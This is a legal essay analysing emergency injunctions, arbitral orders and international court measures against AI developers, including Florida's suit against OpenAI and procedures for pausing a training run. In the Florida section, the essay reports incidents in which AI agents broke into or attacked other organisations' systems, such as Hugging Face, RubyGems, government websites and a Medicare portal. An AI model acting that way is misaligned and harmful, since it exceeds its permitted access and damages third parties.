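Florida's request comes closest to a red-line case. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in the Highlands County circuit court on 1 June, named several OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman, as defendants. The state accuses them of releasing ChatGPT without proper safeguards and misrepresenting its safety, in breach of the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act.

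OpenAI then moved the case to federal court, where it stayed for much of the summer. *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (Breckenridge, 2026) reported in July that the state had asked for the case to be sent back to state court. *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026) reported on 10 September that a federal judge had agreed, ruling that the state's consumer claims did not belong in federal court merely because they relied on violations of a federal law. A defendant can use a move to federal court to take up weeks of an applicant's time without answering the accusations.

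Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction on 28 September, 119 days after suing OpenAI. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* summarizes the main request as a ban on developing AI models without third-party guardrails. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) lists the others. Florida wants the court to make OpenAI keep minors in the state off ChatGPT, stop collecting data on children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards, and stop misrepresenting the chatbot's safety and accuracy. The state also wants OpenAI to stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged, and it objects to the chatbot's use of first-person language.

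Florida sought the order to halt ChatGPT development with notice to OpenAI, which can oppose the request in the ordinary way. The state asked for a "temporary injunction", its name for what federal courts call a preliminary injunction. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) first described the request as an emergency injunction and was then corrected.

The state's evidence about development is mostly about incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke into or attacked other organizations' systems. These include the breach of Hugging Face (a site where developers share models), an attack on the RubyGems coding service, attempts to hack US government websites, and unauthorized access to an Australian Medicare statistics portal. Florida also cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents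 of problematic behavior by models. Walker and Lotz add that most of the incidents investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm.

Uthmeier's lawyers also rely on OpenAI's public statements in favor of restraint. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," the lawyers wrote, calling this a rare case in which the defendants had publicly endorsed the injunction. But a company can support rules for its whole industry and still object to an order that binds it alone while its competitors carry on. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, made a similar point to Axios, saying that OpenAI would work with Florida and other states on policies for the entire industry, "not just one company." That was a press statement, and OpenAI's lawyers will presumably say more in court.

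OpenAI had also recently announced that it was pausing the training of its most capable models until it had more safeguards and "alignment improvements" in place, so it can now argue that there is nothing urgent to stop. Florida can answer, as Doe did, that a company that stops voluntarily can start again whenever it likes. But Doe had a specific reason to distrust the suspension, because OpenAI had reversed one before. Florida would have a similar reason if OpenAI resumed training before meeting its own conditions.

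I doubt that Florida will get the ban on development. Its claims are about how OpenAI sells ChatGPT to Floridians, but the models are developed elsewhere, and an agent that breaks into an Australian health website has not deceived a customer in Florida. A judge would also have to decide who counts as independent under the phrase "independent safety guardrails" and what would satisfy them. The 119-day delay won't help either, although the state can attribute some of it to the case's time in federal court and can point to incidents that came to light after June. The requests about children and misleading safety claims fit the statute much better, and a judge could grant them without restricting development.

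Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026), an entry in a database of technology regulation, still listed the motion as under deliberation in mid-November, about seven weeks after the state filed it. A training run with 72 hours left when the state filed would have finished more than six weeks earlier.

### Larger requests that met opposition

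Other applicants have sued AI developers over copying, corporate structure and training data. The developers in those cases had time to respond, and their responses show what an applicant should expect.

In 2025 Sumi Kim asked a federal court in Virginia for an emergency TRO against nine defendants, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta. She said they had infringed her rights in a system called ResonanceOS. She had not contacted any of them before filing the motion, but they were able to oppose it. In a brief of 16 September, OpenAI (2025) argued first that the court had no power over it. A company is "at home" where it is incorporated and where it has its main office, which for OpenAI were Delaware and California, and Kim had not alleged that it did anything relevant in Virginia.

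On the merits, OpenAI argued that Kim had no registered copyright, which she needed before she could sue for infringement. The registration number she gave was the kind that the Copyright Office assigns to applications, and searches of its catalog found nothing under her name, her company's or the system's. OpenAI also argued that the alleged intrusions, such as "reverse hash-resonance mapping", would not amount to copying even if they had happened. It said she had listed harms such as "ethical destabilization of public trust in AI collaboration" without facts to show that any was about to occur. It added that she had given up her right to an oral hearing, which suggested that there was no emergency.

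This is only one side's argument, and it is unclear how the court ruled. The motion was the third document in the court file and OpenAI's opposition was the seventy-eighth, which suggests that nobody treated the motion as an emergency. The argument about jurisdiction is a risk for better applicants too, because someone who wants a TRO tonight has no time to argue about whether they are in the right state. The safe choice against OpenAI is to file in California or Delaware.

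Elon Musk had far better lawyers than Kim but still lost his motion for a preliminary injunction. In November 2024 he asked a federal court in California to stop OpenAI from converting from a nonprofit into a for-profit business, and from discouraging investors from funding its rivals, which include his company xAI. Law360 lists written oppositions from OpenAI and Microsoft, along with briefs from the advocacy group Encode and Delaware's attorney general. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers denied the motion on 4 March 2025, 95 days after Musk filed it.

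The judge thought it a toss-up whether Musk's early emails with OpenAI's founders had created an enforceable promise to remain a nonprofit, so he had not shown that he would probably win. She accepted that using the public's money to fund an unlawful conversion would cause irreparable harm, and she offered an early trial on that part of the case. An applicant with a respectable but uncertain claim might do well to ask for an early trial from the start. It would come too late to stop an imminent release, but corporate conversions and some training programs take many months.

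Two European cases concerned training more directly. In August 2024 Ireland's data protection regulator asked the High Court in Dublin to stop X from using Europeans' posts to train Grok, xAI's chatbot. X agreed within days to suspend its use of the disputed data, so the court did not have to decide. In May 2025 a German consumer organization asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop Meta from using public Facebook and Instagram posts to train its models, as it planned to do from 27 May. After hearing Meta, the court refused on 23 May because its preliminary view was that the training was lawful. Both applicants objected to the use of particular data, so even if they had won, the companies could have continued training on other material.

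### Stopping a sentence or a name

Courts have been more willing to restrict what a chatbot says about a named person or organization. Campact, a German campaigning group funded by donations, complained that Grok had told X users that the group was funded by taxpayers. On 23 September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued a temporary injunction forbidding xAI to spread the claim. The court treated the statement as xAI's own, even though software had generated it, because it had appeared on Grok's public account. There was no oral hearing. xAI may have been heard in writing, as is now normal in Germany, or it may not have been heard at all.

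German courts can fine a company up to €250,000 for each breach of such an order. xAI therefore had good reason to block the sentence, but it didn't have to withdraw or retrain Grok. The order is still slightly awkward to obey, because a chatbot can produce the same claim in countless wordings and a filter will probably miss some.

Trademark owners have also won quick orders against OpenAI. In June 2025, a court barred it from using the name "io" for its planned hardware, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Blocked From Using ‘Cameo’ Name in Sora Trademark Lawsuit* (2026) describes an order against using "cameo" for features in its video generator. Both orders made OpenAI change a name but did not restrict the technology.

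### Italy's emergency orders

Italy's data protection authority, which did not need a judge's permission, has gone further than any of these courts. On 30 March 2023, without hearing from OpenAI first, it ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. It cited a recent data leak, the lack of a clear legal basis for training on personal data, and the absence of age checks. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT throughout Italy the next day, met the authority by video on 5 April, received a list of conditions on 11 April and restored the service on 28 April, after four weeks. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, got slightly more warning in 2025. The authority sent it questions on 28 January and gave it 20 days to answer. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, and on 30 January the authority issued an urgent order restricting its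 use of Italians' data. DeepSeek had been able to answer questions, but not to contest the order before it was issued. Unlike OpenAI, it did not resolve the matter within a month.

### What separated success from failure

| Case | What the applicant or authority wanted | How far the developer was heard first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brunell v. OpenAI, Vermont, 2026 | No changes to a model | Not at all | Refused the same day |
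| Doe v. OpenAI, San Francisco, 2026 | One user locked out, his chats disclosed, possible victims warned | Four days' notice and a hearing | Lockout and disclosure ordered at the hearing |
| Florida v. OpenAI, 2026 | No new models without independent safeguards; no minors on ChatGPT | Ordinary notice | Undecided after about seven weeks |
| Kim v. OpenAI and others, Virginia, 2025 | An end to alleged infringement by nine defendants | Written opposition | Unclear |
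| Musk v. OpenAI, California, 2025 | No conversion to a for-profit business | Full written argument and a hearing | Refused after 95 days; early trial offered |
| Campact v. xAI, Hamburg, 2025 | One false statement stopped | In writing, if at all | Granted |
| Italian authority and OpenAI, 2023 | No processing of Italians' data | Not at all | Service blocked for four weeks |
| Italian authority and DeepSeek, 2025 | No processing of Italians' data | Questions two days earlier | Restriction ordered |

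The applicants who won in court asked for something the developer could do quickly and cheaply. Doe and Campact could each point to a particular account or sentence that was hurting them, and a judge could check whether the company had obeyed. By contrast, Musk wanted to hold up the restructuring of a company worth many billions of dollars based on some old emails, and Brunell wanted to freeze a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

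Judges may still stop a model in a future case. Brunell and Kim had such weak claims that they would probably have lost whatever they asked for, so their cases are little guide to how a judge would treat a funder with a signed contract and an engineer's affidavit. Florida's motion is a better test, but the state has tied its request to a consumer statute written for other purposes.

In the American cases, no judge restrained a developer that had not had a chance to respond. Doe's lawyers emailed OpenAI's lawyers and got an answer the same day. The clear example of an order made without hearing the developer came from a regulator with its own emergency powers.

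The applicant in the worked case, where a run above the agreed limit has 72 hours left, should probably copy Doe. It could telephone the developer, ask it to pause voluntarily, and apply the next morning for an order that makes that promise binding. If the developer refused, the applicant could ask the judge for a 24-hour pause with a saved checkpoint, which would cost about $7.2 million in idle computing. That is far more than it costs to lock one account, but a third of the cost of a 72-hour pause.

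## Getting an order from an emergency arbitrator

If the developer in the worked case promised, in a contract with an arbitration clause, to stay below the limit, the applicant can apply to an emergency arbitrator instead of a court. The Singapore International Arbitration Centre (SIAC) has allowed emergency arbitrators to make a short order without telling the respondent since January 2025, and the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) in Paris has expressly allowed it since June 2026. The SCC Arbitration Institute in Stockholm, which has offered emergency arbitrators since 2010, still tells the respondent straight away.

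### Who has agreed to arbitrate

Unlike a court, an emergency arbitrator can restrain a company only if it has agreed to arbitrate. The applicant therefore has to produce an arbitration agreement that covers the dispute and binds the developer.

AI companies sign many contracts that could contain an arbitration clause. A cloud company or chip supplier might forbid certain uses of its hardware, and the owner of a model or dataset might license it on similar terms. An investor might make its funding conditional on a safety policy. An outside testing group might get the developer to promise not to release a model until testing is finished. Most of these contracts are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many provide for arbitration, and probably few contain a promise that resembles a red line. Developers could also sign a safety undertaking with one another or with a government, and name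 an arbitration institution in it.

Anyone outside the contract has to seek an order elsewhere. The engineer who reports the run can give evidence but can't apply for an order. Nor can a rival developer or a member of the public who fears the model. A chatbot user may have an arbitration clause in the terms of service, but a dispute about those terms would be unlikely to cover a training run. ICC hearings are closed to outsiders unless the arbitrators and the parties agree otherwise, so the public might never learn that someone had accused a developer of crossing a red line, or that an arbitrator had declined to intervene.

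The same limit protects companies that work for the developer. A&O Shearman's *SIAC Rules 2025’s new ex parte emergency arbitration mechanism* (2024), a law firm's commentary, notes that an arbitrator's preliminary order does not bind third parties, such as a bank that holds the respondent's money. In an AI case the third party is likely to be the cloud company. The arbitrator could order the developer to stop the run but could not order the cloud company to switch off the machines.

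The ICC's *2026 Arbitration Rules* (2026) relax the requirement slightly. An applicant can now use the emergency procedure against a company that did not sign the contract, if the president of the ICC's Court of Arbitration is satisfied that an arbitration agreement binding that company may exist. This would help if a parent company signed the safety promise and a subsidiary runs the chips. But the ICC's procedure doesn't apply when the arbitration agreement arises from a treaty, so it would not be available under a red-line treaty between governments. The SCC accepts emergency applications under investment treaties, though these are made against states.

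### Three procedures and their deadlines

The table compares the ICC's rules with those of the SCC (2023) and the *Arbitration Rules of the Singapore International Arbitration Centre* (SIAC, 2024), which took effect on 1 January 2025.

| Step | SCC | ICC | SIAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent learns of the application | As soon as the SCC receives it | Once the president finds that the emergency rules apply, or after the decision on a preliminary order if the applicant asks for one at the start | When the applicant files, or after the decision on a protective preliminary order |
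| Appointment of the emergency arbitrator | SCC aims for 24 hours | Normally within 2 days | SIAC aims for 24 hours |
| Main decision | Within 5 days of the arbitrator receiving the case | Within 15 days of the arbitrator receiving the file | Within 14 days of the appointment |
| Order without notice | None | Preliminary order, with no deadline for the decision | Protective preliminary order, decided within 24 hours of the appointment |
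| Papers sent to the respondent afterwards | Not applicable | ICC sends the application and the request as soon as the arbitrator has decided | SIAC sends the order; within 12 hours the applicant delivers all the papers and an account of anything said orally |
| Respondent's chance to answer the order | Not applicable | Immediately | At the earliest practicable time |
| Expiry of the order without notice | Not applicable | No fixed date | 14 days, or 3 days if the applicant neither certifies delivery of the papers nor explains the failure |
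| Deadline for starting the arbitration itself | 30 days after the decision | 10 days after the application | 7 days after the application |

Each institution can extend the deadline for the main decision.

Suppose the applicant in the worked case files with 72 hours of the run left. At the SCC, an arbitrator appointed after 24 hours could take five more days, so the decision might come three days after the run had finished. At SIAC, an arbitrator appointed after 24 hours has another 24 hours to decide on a protective preliminary order, so an order could still stop the last day of training. At the ICC, the appointment could take 48 hours. The arbitrator would then have to decide on a preliminary order within a day to affect the run, and the rules don't require that.

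The period may also start later than the applicant expects. SIAC counts its 24 hours from the later of the application and the payment. Under SCC's guide, *Emergency arbitrator*, the period likewise starts only when the application is complete and the money has arrived. The ICC charges $50,000 and will not appoint anyone until it has been paid. The fee is about the cost of ten minutes of computing on the developer's 100,000 accelerators, but an applicant that files on a Friday evening and can't send the money until Monday morning has lost most of the 72 hours.

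Institutions often appoint emergency arbitrators sooner than their own deadlines require. HSF Kramer's *HKIAC publishes 2025 statistics* (2026) reports that the Hong Kong International Arbitration Centre took an average of 15 hours and 11 minutes to appoint an emergency arbitrator in 2025, although the arbitrators then took 12.1 days to decide. An arbitrator can also make a first order very quickly. In an ICC construction dispute in spring 2026, an emergency arbitrator apparently made an interim order in less than two hours, according to LCF, the law firm for the party that the order went against. LCF's client objected and, by LCF's account, got the order modified. On 16 May, after an oral hearing, the arbitrator dismissed all of the other side's claims. The dispute predates the ICC's new rules, so the arbitrator must have relied on the old ones for the power to make such a quick order.

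### Asking for secrecy

At SIAC, an applicant who wants a secret order must first persuade the president of SIAC's Court of Arbitration to accept the request. If the president refuses, SIAC tells all the parties, and the application continues in the ordinary way. At the ICC, the respondent also receives the papers once the arbitrator has decided, whatever the decision. An applicant who fears that the developer will upload the weights early therefore takes a risk by asking for secrecy, because a refusal would alert the developer and could prompt the upload.

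Refusals seem to be common so far. SIAC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records four requests for protective preliminary orders in the procedure's first year. SIAC accepted one, and in the other three it appointed an emergency arbitrator only after all parties had received the application. Pinsent Masons' *SIAC's record year underscores global reach and India's strategic importance* describes the accepted request as "granted", but SIAC reports only that it accepted it. Accepting a request means appointing an arbitrator to consider it, so possibly nobody obtained a secret order at SIAC in 2025.

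SIAC's rules give a restrained respondent more definite protection than the ICC's do. A lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *ICC expands emergency arbitration and introduces ‘ex parte’ preliminary orders* contrasts SIAC's 12-hour deadline for notifying the other side with the ICC's flexible wording, such as "immediately". A&O Shearman's *ICC 2026 Rules* also describes the ICC's approach as more flexible, and as a reasonable balance. That balance may suit a dispute about shares or a building site, but the lack of an expiry date is a serious defect for a developer whose idle chips cost $300,000 an hour. An ICC arbitrator should put an expiry time in any preliminary order against a training run.

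A court would require the applicant to disclose the facts that hurt its own case. Neither SIAC's provisions on protective preliminary orders nor the ICC's article on preliminary orders expressly requires this, but an arbitrator can and should still ask for those facts.

A few smaller or more specialized institutions also allow orders without notice. JD Supra's *Key Changes in the 2025 SIAC Arbitration Rules* names the Swiss Arbitration Centre and the Arbitrators' and Mediators' Institute of New Zealand. A developer can exclude the procedure in new contracts, but it should check its old ones too. SIAC's 2025 rules apply to any arbitration that starts after they took effect, unless the parties agreed otherwise, so a developer that signed a SIAC clause in 2022 may have unknowingly accepted orders without notice.

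### Does pausing a training run fit the wording?

SIAC and the ICC limit what an arbitrator can order without notice to the other party. Under both sets of rules, a preliminary order directs a party "not to frustrate the purpose" of the application or of the interim measure the applicant wants. An arbitrator can pause a training run without notice only if that wording covers such a pause.

Some orders fit the new rule easily, such as one telling the developer not to delete its training logs, publish the weights or copy them to another country. When ICC (2026) explained the rule, it gave asset dissipation and the destruction of evidence as examples of what a respondent might do if warned. Either act could make the later decision pointless, and the warning might prompt the respondent to do it.

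The training run is different because it will finish in 72 hours whether or not anyone tells the developer about the application. Giving notice would therefore harm the applicant only by adding the few hours it takes to hear a reply. This is a strong reason for an arbitrator to refuse to order a pause without notice, even if the wording could be read to allow one.

The applicant can answer that it has asked the arbitrator to decide whether the run may continue, and that there will be nothing left to decide once the run is over. On this reading, finishing the run would frustrate the application just as destroying the logs would. A&O Shearman's 2024 commentary partly supports this, since it describes preliminary orders as a way to preserve the status quo until the arbitrator rules on the main request. But the parties will disagree about what the status quo is. The developer will say that the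 chips were already running when the applicant filed, while the applicant will say that the status quo is the agreed limit, from which the developer departed. An SCC emergency arbitrator accepted an argument similar to the applicant's in a dispute over a promise not to compete, treating compliance with the contract as the state of affairs to preserve.

The applicant wants the developer never to train above the limit. A pause would not formally grant that, because a developer that has saved a checkpoint can finish the run later if it wins. Refusing a pause comes closer to a final decision, because the developer will have completed the training before the arbitrator can consider it properly.

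The cost to the developer weighs against pausing the run. A SIAC order can last 14 days, and leaving the chips idle for that long at $7.2 million a day would cost $100.8 million. The remaining 72 hours of training would cost only $21.6 million. An arbitrator who pauses the run for the full period would thus impose a loss almost five times the cost of the disputed work, without having heard from the developer.

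What the applicant fears also matters. With 72 hours left in a 90-day training run, the latest checkpoint is probably nearly as capable as the finished model will be, so a pause does little to reduce the danger. If the applicant fears what the model could do, an order to keep the weights on their present machines, unused and unpublished, protects it better than a pause and burdens the developer much less. Adding a pause helps only if the contract forbids the training itself, or if the applicant has evidence that the last stretch of training is unusually dangerous.

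The better view is that an arbitrator can order the developer without notice to preserve the logs and checkpoints and not to move, use or publish the weights, but should give at least a few hours' notice before ordering a pause. SIAC's rules suit this approach because they include a separate power to make a preliminary order while the arbitrator waits for written submissions, and that power does not contain the words about frustrating the purpose. The arbitrator could telephone both sides on the first evening and order a 24-hour pause while they prepare their submissions. This is harder for ICC arbitrators because their article uses the narrow wording whether or not the respondent knows about the request.

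Parties can avoid the problem when they write the contract. A safety undertaking could, for example, allow an emergency arbitrator to order a pause of up to 48 hours without notice if the applicant produces credible evidence that a run has crossed the limit. The developer would then have agreed in advance to bear the risk of a mistaken pause, which is much fairer than having that risk imposed through a disputed reading of "frustrate".

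### How often applicants win

Emergency arbitrators refuse more applications than they grant. Lowther and Hummelmose (2026), in *SCC Practice Note*, counted 67 applications to the SCC by the end of 2025 and analyzed the most recent outcomes. The ICC received 30 applications in 2025, bringing its total since 2012 to 287 (ICC, 2026). HSF Kramer (2025) reported the ICC's results for 2024.

| Institution and years | Outcomes counted | Fully granted | Partly granted | Refused or dismissed |
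|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCC, 2019–2022 | 22 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| SCC, 2023–2025 | 11 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| ICC, 2024 | 17 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| ICC, 2025 | 25 | 6 | 4 | 15 |

Applicants got everything they asked for in 19 of these 75 cases and part of it in another 12. Of the six recent applications that failed at the SCC, arbitrators refused five and dismissed one for lack of jurisdiction. There are few cases, and none of the SCC's published summaries concerns an AI developer, so these figures are only a rough guide to the chances of stopping a training run.

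SCC arbitrators decide quickly compared with courts. Between 2023 and 2025 they took an average of 5.3 days to decide after receiving the case, and they met the five-day deadline in eight cases out of ten. Even the quickest decision, which took four days, would have been too late for the worked case, and a respondent can delay the decision further. In one case the respondent said on a Friday that it could not answer for a week. The arbitrator gave it until Wednesday, and the SCC extended the deadline for the decision from five days to eight. If an AI developer asked for a similar delay, it would finish the run before filing its defense.

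Most SCC emergency arbitrators ask for four things:

- a reasonable chance that the applicant will win in the end;
- irreparable harm without the order;
- urgency;
- proportionality, meaning that the order does not cost more than the harm justifies.

Irreparable harm is the hardest thing for an applicant to show. Lowther and Hummelmose found that arbitrators accepted it in three of the nine commercial cases and rejected it in six. Applicants did much better at showing a reasonable legal claim, so an applicant with a clear contract should put most of its effort into explaining the harm. One arbitrator thought "serious or substantial harm" would be enough, which is easier to show than the usual requirement of harm that money could not repair.

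The most encouraging precedent for an applicant is an SCC case about ten trademarks. A Danish company had licensed them to a Russian business that used to belong to its corporate group, and the Russian state then put that business under "temporary management". The Danish company applied for an order that the business stop using the marks, and the SCC appointed an arbitrator on the day it received the application. The business sent one email disputing the SCC's jurisdiction. Its only participation in the two online conferences was a call from its supposed legal director, who said he had no authority to represent it. The arbitrator decided that the business had had enough opportunity to be heard and ordered it to stop using the marks. The order was proportionate because the business could go on selling similar products under other brands. Similarly, an order against one training run would look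 more proportionate if the developer could use the chips for a smaller model.

In the non-compete dispute, the arbitrator ordered the respondents to stop competing but refused to make them preserve "any evidence relevant to the dispute", because the request did not say what the evidence was. An applicant who wants an AI developer to preserve evidence should therefore specify it, for example as the logs of a named run and the checkpoints saved between stated dates. The arbitrator also rejected the argument that the applicant had waited too long, saying the delay did not affect urgency. The Minnesota judge who turned down xAI took the opposite view. An applicant that has delayed may therefore do better in arbitration, although one SCC decision doesn't establish a rule.

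A dispute over an industrial contract shows how an applicant can prove urgency. The respondent had threatened to call on a financial guarantee and did not promise to wait when it had the chance. The arbitrator relied on both facts in granting the order. If the developer in the worked case refused to promise a pause, the applicant would have similar evidence.

One arbitrator refused to stop a company from selling its product to other customers, partly because that would have meant weighing those customers' interests, which the arbitrator considered outside the scope of the emergency case. The same reasoning would make it very hard to shut down an AI service that thousands of businesses use. Another arbitrator said that the standard for granting an order should be considerably higher than in an ordinary arbitration, because an emergency arbitrator cannot change the decision after making it.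 This is puzzling, since the SCC's rules allow an emergency arbitrator to amend or revoke a decision when a party gives reasons.

### The argument over secret orders in arbitration

Lawyers argued about arbitral orders made without notice to the other party long before SIAC and the ICC adopted them. In the early 2000s, members of the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) were revising its Model Law, which countries can copy into their own arbitration statutes. They considered letting arbitrators order interim measures without notice, and the proposal nearly caused the revision to fail.

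Hans van Houtte, a Belgian law professor and arbitrator, published ten reasons in 2004 against letting arbitrators make orders without warning the other side. One of his main objections was that arbitration depends on both sides trusting the arbitrators, and a private conversation with one side damages that trust. He also thought courts were better placed to make surprise orders because they can enforce them. James Castello, an American arbitration lawyer, had defended the proposal the year before. He argued that warning the other side sometimes leads to the loss of what an interim measure should protect, and that parties who chose arbitration should not have to go to court to prevent this.

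In 2006, UNCITRAL compromised by letting tribunals make preliminary orders without notice, subject to limits. Under Article 17B of the Model Law, a tribunal can make such an order if it considers that disclosing the request to the respondent would risk frustrating the measure. Article 17C requires the tribunal to then immediately give the respondent all the papers and a chance to respond, and the order expires after 20 days. The order binds the parties, but a court can't enforce it. A&O Shearman notes that Hong Kong adopted these provisions and Singapore did not.

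Article 17B supports the view that an arbitrator should not pause the run in the worked case without first warning the developer. It requires the tribunal to consider what effect the warning would have, and a warning would not make the run finish any sooner. SIAC and the ICC left this requirement out of their rules, but it is hard to see why an arbitrator would need to act in secret unless a warning could undermine the order.

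Van Houtte's point about trust is weaker for emergency arbitrators. Under the SIAC and SCC rules, the emergency arbitrator can't join the tribunal that decides the case unless the parties agree, and the ICC forbids it even if they do, so the person who spoke privately with the applicant will not normally write the final award. SIAC has kept its ban on private communications with the main tribunal, which suggests that it took the objection seriously.

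Wolters Kluwer's *SIAC Rules 2025*, a commentary that favors the new procedure, quotes Gary Born, who wrote one of the standard books on international arbitration. Born says that an order without notice "can virtually never accomplish any serious purpose" in arbitration, because arbitrators can't force anyone to obey. An applicant asks for an order without notice when it doesn't trust the respondent, and one it can't trust will probably ignore an arbitrator too.

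The commentary replies that disobeying the order would damage the respondent's position in the arbitration, and that parties regularly ask for interim orders whose enforcement is uncertain. Both points are true, but they don't fully answer Born's objection, which concerns respondents who would rather lose the arbitration than give up the assets.

Some AI developers would bring a release forward if they learned of an application for an order, because nothing yet prohibited the release, but would obey an order once they received one. A large company with a general counsel, investors and government customers may well behave this way. A preliminary order is useful against such a company but nearly useless against a developer that would defy it by smuggling its weights abroad. An applicant with evidence that a developer would do this should go to a court.

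### When a court will back the arbitrator

An emergency arbitrator can't jail anyone for contempt, and in one SCC case the arbitrator noted that the applicable law generally didn't allow arbitrators to attach a financial penalty to an emergency decision. But according to A&O Shearman, the main tribunal may order a party that disobeys to pay costs, or may draw conclusions against it. Under the ICC's rules, the tribunal must decide any claim about a failure to comply. These consequences may come a year after the developer has released the model.

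Whether a court will help in the meantime depends on the country. Under England's Arbitration Act 2025, in force since 1 August 2025, an emergency arbitrator whose order is disobeyed can issue a peremptory order, which repeats the demand with a deadline, and a court can enforce that second order. By statute, courts in Singapore and Hong Kong can enforce emergency arbitrators' orders, and India's Supreme Court upheld one in 2021 in a dispute between Amazon and an Indian retailer. In 2013, a federal court in New York confirmed an emergency award requiring Yahoo to keep moving its search advertising to Microsoft's system. Swedish courts generally do not enforce arbitrators' interim decisions, which weakens an SCC order if the developer and its computers are in Sweden. These rules and cases concern orders made after the respondent had a chance to be heard. A&O Shearman warns that national courts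 may not be prepared to enforce preliminary orders.

England's procedure is also slow when only hours remain. The applicant must get a first order, prove that the developer disobeyed it, get a peremptory order and wait for that order's deadline to pass before the court can intervene. With 72 hours left, it would be quicker to ask a court for an injunction directly. The ICC's rules expressly allow a party to do this before an emergency application or, in appropriate circumstances, after one, without waiving the arbitration agreement. California's courts can also issue temporary orders in disputes that belong in arbitration, if the eventual award might otherwise be ineffectual.

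English courts are more reluctant. They can act in support of an arbitration only if the arbitrators, or the institution, have no power to act or can't act effectively in time. In *Gerald Metals v. Timis* (2016), the High Court held that the availability of an emergency arbitrator can rule out court help. In the worked case, the applicant could explain that the SCC's five days, or the ICC's two days for an appointment, would use up most or all of the run. That would be harder to argue about SIAC, which aims to have a decision within 48 hours. However, the 2025 Act confirms that English courts can make supporting orders against people outside the arbitration agreement, so a court could in principle restrain the cloud company that the arbitrator can't reach.

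## Halting a state's AI work through an international court or agreement

All the orders so far bind companies. They are of little use if a government runs the AI project itself, or refuses to stop the company that does, because a national court generally can't give orders to a foreign state. An international court can, but only if the state has agreed. Two international courts have ordered a state to stop something before holding a hearing, one of them within 24 hours. No state has accepted such a power over its AI work, although researchers have drafted agreements that would limit that work.

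### Two orders made before a hearing

The faster order concerned the planned execution of Walter LaGrand. Arizona had arrested him and his brother Karl, both Germans, in 1982, and its courts had sentenced them to death. The Vienna Convention on Consular Relations required the authorities to tell the brothers that they could ask the German consulate for help, but the authorities did not formally tell them until December 1998. Arizona executed Karl on 24 February 1999 and planned to execute Walter on 3 March.

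At 7:30 p.m. on 2 March, Germany applied to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court in The Hague that decides disputes between states. According to the Court's order in *LaGrand (Germany v. United States of America)* (1999), the Court told the US government about the application that day, and its vice-president met representatives of both countries at nine the next morning. Germany asked the Court to issue an order without a hearing. The American representative objected strongly, saying that Germany had applied very late in a case that US courts had considered at length.

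The International Court of Justice announced that it would give its decision at 7 p.m., 23 and a half hours after Germany applied and four hours before Walter LaGrand's execution. It unanimously told the United States to "take all measures at its disposal" to keep him alive until the final judgment.

The Court used Article 75(1) of its Rules, which lets it consider provisional measures (its name for interim measures) on its own initiative. It said that in extreme urgency it could do so without an oral hearing, though it had never used the power before. In *Separate Opinion of President Schwebel*, Schwebel (1999), the Court's American president, thought this was a misuse of the rule, because Germany had requested the measures and Article 74 provides for a hearing whenever a party does so. He added that Germany could have applied "years ago, months ago, weeks ago, or days ago." Germany said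 it had learned all the facts only on 24 February, after an Arizona official admitted that the state had known the brothers' nationality since 1982. Schwebel had no objection to the order's substance, so he did not vote against it.

The United States had short notice but no hearing, and it then did very little. The State Department forwarded the order to Arizona's governor without comment. The Solicitor General told the US Supreme Court that an ICJ order of this kind "is not binding and does not furnish a basis for judicial relief." The Supreme Court denied Germany's request, partly because it had come so late. The governor had already rejected the state clemency board's advice to grant a 60-day reprieve, and Arizona executed Walter LaGrand that day.

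Two years later, the International Court of Justice (2001) held that its order had been binding. In the English text of its Statute, such measures "ought to be taken", which the United States read as advice, but in the French text they must be taken. The Court reasoned that it could not settle disputes if one side could destroy the disputed right while the case was pending. It added that an order was not optional just because the Court could not enforce it. The Court found that the United States had broken its obligation because it could have done more even in a few hours, for instance by asking the governor for a temporary stay.

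The ruling leaves a gap that would matter in an AI case, because the order required the United States only to do what it could. American lawyers pointed out that the federal government shares power with the states. A government told to halt a private company's training run could similarly reply that it has no legal power to do so. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that an ICJ judgment is not automatically enforceable in American courts. The United States had already withdrawn in 2005 from the protocol that had allowed Germany to sue it.

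The European Union's top court has a clearer rule for acting before the other side has replied, and more influence over the states it restrains. On 20 July 2017 the European Commission sued Poland over logging in the Białowieża Forest, one of Europe's best-preserved natural forests. Poland said it was fighting an outbreak of bark beetle. The Commission asked for an order under Article 160(7) of the court's Rules of Procedure, which lets the court impose interim measures before the respondent has submitted its observations. The court's vice-president granted the order on 27 July, to last until the court had considered the request properly.

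According to the later order in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *European Commission v Republic of Poland* (2017), Poland replied in writing on 4 August and first argued its case at a hearing on 11 September, 46 days after the logging ban. Poland complained that the Commission had let nine months pass at an earlier stage of the dispute. A similar delay counted heavily against xAI in Minnesota, but here it did not prevent the order. The delay does show that Poland had long known about the dispute, even though it had not yet answered the request for a ban.

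Poland's ruling party vowed to continue logging, according to *EU demands reassurance ancient forest* (2017), an AFP report. In September the Commission produced satellite images of logging in places where public safety did not seem to require it, and asked for a financial penalty. Poland argued that the EU treaties allow fines only after a separate lawsuit. On 20 November the court rejected that argument, confirmed the ban and said it would charge Poland at least €100,000 a day if it found a breach. It allowed felling that was strictly necessary for public safety, but Poland had to justify each use of the exception, for example with before-and-after photographs. In April 2018 the court ruled that the logging had broken EU law.

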